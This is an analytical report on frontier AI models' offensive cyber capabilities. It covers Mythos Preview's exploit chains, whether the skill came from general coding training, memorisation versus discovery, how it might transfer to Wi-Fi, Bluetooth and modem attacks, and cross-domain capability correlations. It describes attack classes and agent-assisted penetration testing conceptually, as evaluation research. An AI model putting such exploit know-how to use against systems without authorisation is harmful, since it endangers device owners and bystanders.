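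Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators tested an early version, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Several older tests were also too easy to separate the models, since both scored near the maximum. By contrast, some of the flaws in ExploitGym cannot be exploited at all. Its makers estimated that 60–70% can be. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the feasible tasks, compared with 17% of the full set.

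The evidence of a jump in discovery is much weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole project for one, but this suggests that some of the necessary knowledge was already widespread.

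The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in discovery may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Anthropic's statement about training is therefore most worth explaining as it applies to exploit development, where the gain is best established.

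### The exploit chains of October 2026

Anthropic reported further progress on 27 October in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed over the preceding months. Most were chains, in which one vulnerability gives the attacker the access needed to use the next.

The Chrome attack combined four vulnerabilities to let a malicious web page escape the browser's sandbox and reach the rest of the computer. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that in Anthropic's demonstration on a Mac, the Calculator program opened after the page loaded, without another click. A chain in Apple's Safari browser let one website read other websites' data. The model also found a way to extract photos from a locked Android phone, but the attacker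 needed physical access and a USB connection. The Windows attack could crash a server and keep it down, but did not give access to its data.

Mythos Preview's most notable failure in April was on Linux, where several thousand scans did not produce a working remote attack. Less than seven months later, Anthropic's new model gained full control of a Linux server over the network, with no password and no action by the victim. As the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна notes, the attack worked only on machines with a particular network configuration, so it did not threaten every Linux server.

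Software makers' responses confirm part of the report. Google assigned 62 identifiers to the Chrome vulnerabilities, including 13 sandbox escapes, and had patched them all by version 156. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) adds that Google and Apple credited Anthropic's researchers and Claude for some of the fixes. It also reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, could not find the Android fix in public records.

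A patch confirms that a vulnerability was real, but it doesn't show how the model found it or how much help it had. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* points out that Anthropic claims little human involvement without explaining what its researchers contributed at each step. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that no one has independently replicated the results. The October attacks also cannot confirm the April statement, which was about the training of a different model.

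### What "not explicitly trained" rules out

Anthropic's sentence about training could describe at least three situations, which differ in how much they support the argument for transfer.

| Possible meaning | What the training contained | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| No security tasks | No practice at finding, repairing or exploiting vulnerabilities at any stage | A full inventory of training tasks, including ordinary coding tasks with security content |
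| Some security tasks, but not as a goal | Such practice within a broad mix of coding work, with no aim of producing a skilled exploit writer | The number and kind of these tasks, and the skill of a copy trained without them |
| Security text only | Articles, code and reports about vulnerabilities in the pretraining data, but no practice | The same inventory, plus a search of the pretraining data |

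The words "explicitly" and "to have these capabilities" describe Anthropic's aim, so the sentence rules out only training meant to make the model good at exploits. A company could truthfully have written the same sentence after training a model on security tasks for another purpose, such as teaching it to repair vulnerabilities so that it became a better programmer.

The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* paraphrased the statement as a claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. That may be true, but it goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. Help Net Security quoted the original sentences in full and so preserved their ambiguity.

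According to a footnote in the April post, when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model in a few cases referred to exploit walkthroughs that others had published. Its pretraining data therefore presumably included at least some security text. The footnote does not show whether the model was also trained to perform security tasks.

The strongest evidence for transfer would be a model that had only read about exploits and learned to write them by practising other kinds of programming. If Mythos Preview had practised repairing vulnerabilities, exploiting them was a much smaller step, because repairing a flaw often requires reproducing it and understanding what goes wrong, which is also how work on an exploit begins. Hu and colleagues found transfer even between mathematics and code, so one would expect practice at repair to improve exploitation. The developer might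 still not have planned the capability, but would have had good reason to test for it.

### Targeted reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

A rival explanation is that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on attacks, probably through reinforcement learning. Exploit development suits this method very well because engineers have a vast amount of free software to practise on, and checking by computer whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the tools to train coding agents, and its safety evaluators had built hacking tests that engineers could have converted into training tasks.

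The main evidence for this view is that Mythos Preview's scores rose enormously on security tasks, substantially on software repair and less in most other areas. Proponents argue that a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training on that skill, while a larger model or more pretraining tends to produce modest gains in all areas.

This is an inference from public information by people without access to Anthropic's training records. The uneven scores could also have another explanation. An exploit takes many steps, and moderate gains compound over them, so they can raise its success rate far more than that of a shorter task, especially one that earlier models already did well. The ExploitBench results are consistent with this explanation, because earlier Claude models had reached the intermediate stages. They would also be consistent with Anthropic having started to train on attacks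 several models earlier.

GPT-5.5's performance also leaves open whether exploit skill was an unplanned result of training. Two companies' models reached a similar level within weeks of each other, as one would expect if the skill follows from general progress in coding. But if attacks make good training tasks, both companies could have independently noticed this and trained their models on them.

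Anthropic's statement deserves some weight on this point, because the company was in a position to know and many of its employees could contradict a false account. The statement would be hard to reconcile with a large training programme aimed at exploits, but easier to reconcile with a smaller number of attack tasks in a general coding mix. In that case, the two explanations differ mainly in how much those tasks contributed.

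A controlled experiment could measure that contribution. Anthropic could take two copies of the model from before the relevant stage of training, give both the same general coding practice, and add security tasks for only one. If the copy without them became nearly as good at exploits, general training would be the main cause. Testing saved versions from the original training run would take less compute and would show whether exploit skill had risen before any security tasks began. Evaluators without access to the training could compare the model's gains on exploit tasks with its gains on equally long and difficult debugging tasks unrelated to security. Similar gains would favour the general explanation, while a much larger gain on exploits would favour targeted training.

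If targeted training was the main cause, Mythos Preview would be much weaker evidence for unplanned capabilities, and other developers could probably reproduce the skill with smaller models and suitable practice tasks. Transfer would still have played a part. Reinforcement learning can reward a successful attack only if the model sometimes succeeds, and general coding skill makes the first successes possible.

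### Remembering a flaw or discovering one

Another objection is that the model may have remembered much of what it seemed to work out. Carlini and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by focusing on zero-days. They argue that these cannot have been in the training data, so the model must have discovered them rather than remembered them.

That argument rules out that the model recalled the same flaw, but not that it recognized a similar one. Programmers copy code between projects and repeat each other's mistakes, so an unknown flaw in one program may closely resemble a published flaw in another. Critics argued that this was true of the FreeBSD vulnerability. If they are right, the model may have found it by matching a pattern in its training data, which would make the case weaker evidence of reasoning.

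The vulnerability's resemblance to an older flaw would do more to explain how Mythos Preview found it than how the model exploited it. An attacker who knows that a certain mistake is dangerous still has to work out how to use it to take over a particular server, and most of Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models was in exploitation. The older flaw was probably in Opus 4.6's training data too, yet Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit the FreeBSD vulnerability, so access to the text alone seems insufficient. Carlini and colleagues accept that Mythos Preview relied on well-understood techniques, but reply that most human attackers do too.

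To find out whether the model recognised the FreeBSD flaw from a similar older one, Anthropic would first have to search the training data for the older flaw and any published exploit for it. Researchers could then rewrite the FreeBSD code so that it kept the mistake but no longer resembled the older code, and see whether the model still found it. Training a copy of the model without the older material would be a stronger test, but far more expensive. The answer matters less to defenders, because a model that can recognise every unrepaired copy of an old mistake is dangerous even if it never finds a new kind of flaw.

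Other tests used flaws too recent for the models to remember from training. Cheng and colleagues gave Claude models 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, which attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, with up to eight attempts at each. It stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model, Opus 4.7, though the dollar figures depend heavily on a few valuable contracts. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits, and 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches into full control of the machine.

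One ExploitBench result is even harder to attribute to published text. Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a V8 flaw. All publicly known exploits for that flaw depended partly on chance. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later Anthropic test of nine models on 21 known logic bugs, which occur when a program breaks one of its own intended rules. The models received the unrepaired source code without being told which rule was broken. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and the much later Mythos 5.2 found 15. To measure memory directly, the researchers also asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code.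 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none, but Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards.

Nine of the bugs were not recalled by any model. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the models improved even on bugs they showed no sign of remembering. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other 12. Memory may explain this higher rate, but those bugs may also have been easier, since Opus 4.5 found four of them without recalling any. With so few bugs, the size of the memory effect is uncertain, and a model might still benefit from something it read but could not report when asked.

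## From software exploits to wireless networks

Mythos Preview's strongest results were on browsers, operating systems and servers. Attacking a wireless network involves software too, but it may also require a password and a radio within range. Wireless networks are a useful test of the argument for transfer because some parts of the task are much closer to the model's known skills than others.

In a home Wi-Fi network, a router exchanges radio signals with a chip in each phone or laptop. Firmware in the chip turns the signals into data, and the operating system controls the chip through a program called a driver. Both sides follow a protocol, a set of rules for connecting, agreeing on encryption keys and resending lost messages. The owner chooses a password and settings, such as whether older devices may connect. An attacker can therefore look for a weakness in the code, the protocol, the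 password and settings, or the radio link. Bluetooth and mobile networks have much the same parts, although a phone proves its identity to a mobile network with a key on its SIM instead of a shared password.

### Code in drivers and firmware

In 2021 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef published FragAttacks, a collection of flaws in how Wi-Fi devices split and reassemble messages. Three were in the Wi-Fi standard, and the others were programming mistakes, such as accepting unencrypted data on a network that requires encryption. Every product Vanhoef tested had at least one flaw, and manufacturers released updates to fix them.

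Finding programming mistakes like these is close to what Mythos Preview already does. Many Wi-Fi drivers are part of the Linux kernel, so their code is public and probably in the training data. But Mythos Preview's lowest success rate in ExploitGym was on the kernel, so it may find many more driver flaws than it can exploit.

Firmware is harder to study. Manufacturers rarely publish the source code, so an attacker has to get a copy of the firmware and reverse-engineer it. The firmware may run on an unusual processor, and a crash may leave no record of what went wrong.

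Carlini and colleagues call Mythos Preview "extremely capable" at reverse engineering. They give the model a finished program without its source code, and it reconstructs plausible source code for it. The model then searches the reconstruction for vulnerabilities and checks them against the original program, since the reconstruction may contain errors. Anthropic used this method offline on closed-source browsers and operating systems. It reports finding ways to crash servers remotely, as well as firmware vulnerabilities that gave its researchers full control of smartphones.

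The smartphone result is the closest of these findings to an attack on a wireless device, but Anthropic gives almost no detail. A phone has separate firmware for starting up, for Wi-Fi and for its mobile modem, and Anthropic does not specify in the post which had the flaws. Nor does it specify whether an attacker would have to hold the phone or run an app on it, or could attack it wirelessly from within radio range.

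Results may be weaker on most firmware. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. It predicts that Mythos will be least able to exploit software such as medical-device firmware and older embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). However, an attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the missing knowledge and rely on the model for reasoning. *Sovereign by necessity?* also reported a sharp drop in AI performance on reverse engineering. Anthropic's claim is compatible with that result if Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models, or if phones are better documented than most devices.

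Public records confirm some related findings. Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. The published entry closest to Wi-Fi is a memory error in the code that Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, uses to decrypt part of a Wi-Fi login message. The error endangers the person inspecting the traffic, not the router, but its discovery shows that a Claude model can find mistakes in code that processes Wi-Fi messages.

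The dashboard also lists two flaws in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to assign network addresses and look up website names. One flaw can make the program hang, and the other can corrupt its memory. Both are in code that handles ordinary network messages, which are the same over a cable as over Wi-Fi. General exploit skill therefore already applies to part of a wireless router's software, without any knowledge of radio.

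Phone modems are more specialised. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) concerns flaws in 5G modems that an attacker can reach before the phone and the network have confirmed each other's identity. It cites a 2021 project that compared modem software with the written specifications of cellular protocols. Language models should be well suited to comparing long documents with code. Researchers can also run some modem firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the modem's hardware on an ordinary computer. Another project the paper cites tries to bridge the gap between emulator tests and over-the-air tests, so success in an emulator may not carry over fully to a real phone.

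### The protocol's rules

In 2017 Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks then used. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it agrees on a fresh encryption key with the router. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard allows the router to send part of this exchange again. An attacker within range could use this repetition to make the device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which let the attacker work out the contents of some messages. The attack did not reveal the password, and software updates fixed the problem.

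Devices that followed the standard correctly were also vulnerable, so nobody could have found this flaw by comparing a device's code with the standard. Researchers had proved mathematically that the exchange was secure, but their proofs did not cover how often a device installs the key.

Mythos Preview's known skills are less suited to finding this kind of flaw. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. For example, it understands that a login function should admit only authorised users. That helps it find where a device departs from a standard, but finding KRACK meant noticing that the standard itself did not provide the security its designers intended. A model could do much of this work without a radio, by analysing the protocol mathematically or by running Wi-Fi software with simulated radios. Transfer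 is therefore plausible, but none of the findings Anthropic has published is a design flaw in a wireless standard.

The closest parallel is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data reliably. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets a receiver report exactly which parts of a transmission have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the remaining gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was reasonable, but not the start. This was usually harmless, but an attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed, and the computer treated the number as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

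Both KRACK and the OpenBSD flaw depend on messages a device would not normally receive and on how the device tracks the state of a connection. Finding the OpenBSD flaw is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can reason about network protocol code. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason about protocol design, because the flaw was a coding mistake.

Wireless security also depends on cryptography libraries, which are ready-made code for encrypting data and checking identities. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found mistakes in some of the world's most popular libraries. Some of the mistakes would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's or server's identity, and others would let an attacker decrypt private communications. The mistakes were in the libraries' code, not in the cryptographic methods it implements.

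Anthropic says billions of devices use one of these libraries, wolfSSL. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that forges certificates, so an attacker could set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The dashboard lists 12 published findings in wolfSSL, including a failure to check whether someone has altered encrypted data.

Many company Wi-Fi networks also use certificates to prove to a laptop that it is logging in to the real network. A forged certificate could help an attacker imitate such a network if the laptop used the vulnerable cryptography library to check certificates. Anthropic's example, however, concerned a website.

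### Which findings outsiders can check

The public evidence for these findings varies considerably.

| April finding | Public evidence | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | A full technical explanation, which readers can compare with OpenBSD's public code | That the model found it without help after the first request |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | Identifiers and short descriptions for flaws in wolfSSL, Botan and other libraries | Which Claude model found each flaw, except where Anthropic has named it |
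| Reverse engineering of closed-source software | Cryptographic fingerprints of documents on a phone lock-screen bypass and a remote crash | How accurate the reconstructions were and how many serious flaws they revealed |
| Control of smartphones through firmware | No published details | Which phones and firmware were affected, and what access an attacker needed |

The dashboard covers only open-source software, so the absence of the smartphone flaws is not a reason to doubt them. Anthropic's wider record gives the claim some credibility. External security firms reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real vulnerabilities. Anthropic hired those firms, though, and the confirmed findings include some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The review also did not measure how often the models succeed on closed firmware.

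### Passwords and configuration

Skill at exploiting software helps little against a strong password. *WiFiPenTester* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2026) explains that on a WPA2 network with a shared password, someone who records a device logging in can test guesses later without contacting the network again. Ordinary software already automates this guessing, so whether it succeeds depends mainly on the password.

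An attacker who can test a million passwords per second can try a list of ten million common passwords in ten seconds. But if the password is 12 random lower-case letters and digits, there are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possibilities, and testing them all would take about 150,000 years. A language model might make better guesses at a password that a person invented, but not at a random one.

WPA3, the successor to WPA2, is supposed to prevent this offline guessing by requiring contact with the network for each guess. In 2019 Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen described a group of attacks, called Dragonblood, that could defeat this protection. Some networks accepted both WPA2 and WPA3 so that older devices could connect, and an attacker could force newer devices back to WPA2. In other cases, the time a device took over a calculation revealed information about the password. Updates and stricter settings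 prevent most of these attacks.

The two Dragonblood weaknesses call for different skills. Someone can identify a mixed WPA2 and WPA3 network from its settings, but exploiting a timing leak requires careful measurement and statistics. An agent that can read settings and look up known problems should already be useful for identifying mixed networks.

Language models are well suited to finding other configuration errors for the same reason. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) lists firmware weaknesses such as outdated libraries with known flaws, passwords stored in the code and unnecessary services left open to the network. An agent can recognise many of these by reading files and comparing version numbers, without inventing a new exploit.

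In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Internet of Things, everyday devices such as cameras and thermostats that are connected to a network. One agent looked for vulnerabilities and another carried out the attacks. In a controlled environment, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, which is the best result rather than the average, and most took less than two minutes on average. The experiment supports transfer to the software on connected devices, but because the agents attacked services that were already vulnerable, it does not estimate how many real devices an agent could break into.

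### WiFiPenTester

*WiFiPenTester*, from January 2026, brings a language model closer to attacking live Wi-Fi than any other published experiment. Al-Sinani and Mitchell built the system for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They wanted to help the specialist choose a target and a strategy when many networks are within range.

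The system ran on a Lenovo laptop, in a virtual machine with the usual security tools. The laptop's built-in Wi-Fi adapter could not monitor and send wireless traffic as needed, so the researchers attached an external USB adapter. For controlled tests, they set up their own access points, the devices that connect other devices to a Wi-Fi network.

All reported experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The system could also use o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but Al-Sinani and Mitchell left them out because they cost more and gave more variable results.

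Each session began with a passive scan. Ordinary software summarised every network detected, including its security protocol, signal strength and number of connected devices. In the paper's example session, the scan found ten networks. The model received this summary and ranked the networks by how feasible it would be to test them, with a score, a confidence level and reasons. The instructions barred it from producing commands.

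A human then chose the target and approved every active step. Conventional tools recorded a login and tested its password against a standard list. The model's other task was to write the final report, for which it received the outcome but not the recovered password. A human also had to approve the cost of each request to the model before it was sent.

Al-Sinani and Mitchell report that the model improved the accuracy and efficiency of target selection, and that its rankings often agreed with expert judgement. But the paper does not give the number of sessions or a comparison with a specialist working alone. It leaves to future work any measurement of accuracy, workload and time, and any comparison with existing tools. This makes the claimed improvement hard to assess. The model generally ranked networks higher if they had strong signals, active devices and weak security, and a simple scoring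 rule might have produced the same ranking.

Small changes in the wording or order of the data sometimes changed the model's ranking. The model also had only a scan taken before the active phase, so it could not adjust when some promising networks did not produce a usable login and some quiet ones unexpectedly became suitable.

The experiment also mainly tested the older security protocols WPA and WPA2, with limited support for WPA3. It is evidence that a model can assist with a Wi-Fi test, but not that it can attack a network by itself. Because GPT-4o mini is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, the experiment cannot show what those models would do with more freedom.

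### The radio link

Al-Sinani and Mitchell gave a model more freedom in an earlier system, PenTest2.0, which tested computers it could already access. The model's reasoning guided a series of commands, and the system ran them and returned the results. The researchers restricted the model in WiFiPenTester because wireless work is less predictable and can affect other people.

An attacker on a wireless network never has complete information, because a radio receives only the signals that reach its antenna. It can miss part of an exchange if a wall blocks the signal or a device is too far away. Chips from different manufacturers also report signal strength on different scales. An agent can often investigate a failed software exploit by reading an error message or examining the memory, but after a failed wireless attempt it may not be able to tell whether its method was wrong or the message never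 arrived.

The signals also change as people carry their phones from room to room, devices go to sleep, and nearby networks interfere with each other. An agent testing software can restart a program in the same state hundreds of times, but it cannot return a wireless network to an earlier state. This makes retries less useful than in software and results harder to reproduce.

Timing is also a difficulty because a Wi-Fi device may require an acknowledgement within tens of microseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to produce an answer. The model has to write or choose a program that can respond quickly enough in its place, and leave the fastest replies to the adapter's chip. Programming skill helps, but the agent has to anticipate what will happen and can correct its program only afterwards.

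A radio transmission can also disrupt devices that belong to other people. Lawful testers must therefore limit what they send and stay within radio regulations. A criminal may ignore the harm, but a sudden loss of service could reveal the attack. The risk to bystanders also gives researchers a reason to avoid autonomous tests on live networks, which may help explain why there is so little evidence.

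Other difficulties are not specific to radio. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes that agents struggle to interpret output from many different tools, maintain a strategy over many steps, and decide when to change approach. Agents have similar problems in software engineering and web navigation. General improvements in agents should therefore help with wireless attacks, even if the agents are not trained on radio.

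Radio engineering experiments suggest that coding skill already carries over to radio work when an agent has good equipment. *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026) treats radio design as a coding task because professional design programs accept scripts. From a single request, Claude Fable 5 designed an antenna with a built-in amplifier for satellite navigation. This is a clear case of a coding agent doing radio work, although antenna design takes place in files and simulations.

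Other agents have operated real radios. *RadioMaster* (2026) uses several agents to turn a user's request into a signal from a software-defined radio, a radio whose signals are largely controlled by software. The agents plan the protocol, generate the signal and configure the hardware. An error at one stage can ruin the next, as in the earlier example of a task with ten necessary steps. *LoopHIL* (2026) describes an agent that writes the firmware for devices at both ends of a radio link and uses measurements from the hardware to correct its work.

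*RemoteRF* (2026) describes a platform that gives researchers remote access to shared radio equipment. AI agents can use it to reserve a device, transmit and receive signals, measure the errors and improve their programs. They completed one over-the-air experiment from start to finish. The platform limits their access and can lock the radios to prevent unsafe or unlawful transmissions.

All these systems were given an easier problem than a real attack. The engineers provide suitable radios and instruments, and LoopHIL's agent controls both ends of the connection. An attacker faces a device that someone else controls, and may be able to observe only part of its behavior. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can program radios, but weak evidence that they can break into wireless networks.

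An agent might obtain a radio if someone brought a computer with an ordinary wireless adapter within range, or if the agent first broke into a laptop or router already there. Its remaining difficulties would depend on which happened.

| Difficulty | Agent with an ordinary adapter in range | Agent inside a nearby device |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information | Remains | Smaller for the device's own network, because the agent may see its settings and traffic |
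| Changing signals | Remain | Remain, although a router or desktop computer at least stays in one place |
| Timing | Suitable programs and the adapter's chip can handle much of it | The same, if the agent has enough control over the device's chip |
| Nearby equipment | A person has to put it there, and some adapters lack the necessary functions | Already there, but the agent cannot change the hardware |
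| Effects on bystanders | Remain, and may expose the attack | Remain, and may also alert the device's owner |

An agent that breaks into a nearby device is the most important case for transfer because exploiting software could remove the need for physical presence. If the device is already connected to the target network, the agent may not have to attack the radio link or guess the password. It would still need a way to reach the device and a vulnerability to exploit, and breaking into one device does not guarantee access to others.

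### How well the evidence supports transfer

As of early November 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled test of a frontier model attacking live Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile networks, though companies or governments may have run such tests privately. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI attack agents across several kinds of network, including drone networks. It cites Net-GPT, which predicted the next packet of drone traffic with 95% accuracy and maintained a position between two communicating parties for 30 minutes without expert help. The survey dates from May 2025, before the leading models of 2026. The accuracy figure measures how well Net-GPT imitated traffic, not how often it could break into a drone's radio link.

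The case for transfer therefore depends on indirect evidence, which is much stronger for some parts of a wireless network than for others.

| Part of the network | Closest evidence | Main gap | Support for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Documented flaws in router software and in code that reads Wi-Fi messages, plus Anthropic's smartphone claim | A public exploit by a model against a Wi-Fi chip or phone modem | Moderate, and stronger where source code is available |
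| Protocol rules | The OpenBSD and cryptography flaws | A model finding a new design flaw like KRACK | Moderate for coding mistakes in protocols, weak for design flaws |
| Passwords and configuration | WiFiPenTester and the VEXAIoT attacks | A comparison with existing tools on real networks | Moderate for configuration, very weak for strong passwords |
| Radio link | Agents that designed antennas or operated laboratory radios | An attack on a device that the agent's operators do not control | Weak |

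These grades apply to current public evidence, so a model may have the skill despite a weak grade. Researchers could run a much better test in a shielded room, which keeps radio signals from reaching outsiders. They could set up identical networks there and in a simulation, then test a frontier model, an older model and a conventional tool on both. The difference between the two models' results would show how much general progress had helped. The drop in success from the simulation to the room would show how much difficulty the radio adds.

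## Whether dangerous capabilities rise together across domains

A model's dangerous capabilities depend partly on its general ability and partly on its training in each domain. A large gain in hacking skill is therefore some reason to worry about biology, but a developer can't reliably infer a model's level in biology from a hacking test alone. Some domains are also more closely related than others. Exploiting software has much more in common with attacking a wireless network than with growing a virus. A simple statistical model helps to describe how closely capabilities in different domains rise together.

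### General ability and domain-specific skill

Suppose researchers test many AI models in several domains. They can write each model's score in a domain as

score = baseline + (weight × general ability) + domain-specific part

The baseline is the average score in that domain. General ability is a single number for each model, the same in every domain. The weight measures how strongly the domain depends on general ability. The domain-specific part covers everything else, such as the effect of extra biology articles in one model's training data.

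To make scores in different domains easier to compare, researchers standardise them by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores are spread. This sets the baseline to zero. If the domain-specific part of a score is unrelated to general ability, the square of the weight on general ability is the share of the variation in scores that general ability explains. A weight of 0.9 gives 0.9² = 81%, and a weight of 0.4 gives 0.4² = 16%.

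| | Weight of 0.9 | Weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by general ability | 81% | 16% |
| Variation specific to the domain | 19% | 84% |
| Expected rise in score, in standard deviations, when general ability rises by one | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the abler of two models also scores higher in the domain | 93% | 62% |

The last row compares two models whose general ability differs by one standard deviation, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Capabilities in both domains rise with general ability, but an evaluator who knows only which model has greater general ability can reliably predict which will score higher in one domain and does little better than chance in the other. The correlation between the two domains is the product of the weights, 0.36, if their domain-specific parts are also unrelated.

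These shares depend on which models the researchers compare. If they compared only leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be a third as large. In the domain with a weight of 0.9, the variance from general ability would then fall from 0.81 to 0.09, while the domain-specific variance would stay at 0.19. General ability would explain only 32% of the variation. It can therefore account for most of the difference between a very small model and a very large one, but much less of the difference between two leading models.

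### Studies of many models

The main published evidence for a strong general factor dates from 2024, when the best models were far weaker than today's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 openly available pretrained models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual skill. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further combinations that capture what remains.

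The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming, so programming skill varied partly separately from general ability. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models, and found that programming skill contributed most to the prediction. They cite an earlier study in which one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and another in which it took three factors to explain 82% of the variation on a different set of tests.

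None of these tests concerned a hazardous domain. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Safetywashing*, a study of which safety tests simply measure general ability. They extracted a general factor from 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests, and it explained 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's score on this factor with its results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

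The rank correlations between hazardous knowledge and general ability were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints them as negative numbers because it counts ignorance of hazardous material as safety.) The correlation for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with no particular connection to weapons, was 0.78. Hazardous knowledge therefore followed general ability at least as closely as advanced science did. Several tests of social bias correlated only weakly with general ability, so high correlations were not inevitable.

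Two features of the study probably raised the correlations. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and such a wide range makes general ability look more important. Most of the tests also used short written questions, as WMDP does. A model that answers such questions well may still be unable to plan an attack or guide someone through an experiment.

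The research organisation Epoch AI applies the idea of a single general ability to newer models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

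where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> plays the part of the weight. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2, the formula predicts a rise from 23% to 88% between those models if the slope is 3, but only from 40% to 66% if the slope is 1.

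The formula has no domain-specific part, so a model's specialisation appears as a gap between its predicted and actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a software repair benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully represent a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity.

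The index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index to check whether academic studies test outdated models. The list does not include biological, chemical or cyber misuse. A rise in the index is therefore a reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but it does not measure them.

### Why correlation across models does not prove transfer

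All these studies compared finished models, so they show that models that do well in one domain tend to do well in others, but not that training in one domain caused the improvement in another. A company with a large budget can buy more computing power, biology texts and programming exercises. Its models would lead in both biology and programming even if neither kind of training helped the other.

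Scores in biology and code can rise in perfect step across models without any transfer between the two skills. This would happen if three developers spent one, two and three million dollars on biology training, each spent the same amount on code training, and each skill depended only on the money spent on it. If the developer that spent the most then cancelled its code training, its model's biology score would not change.

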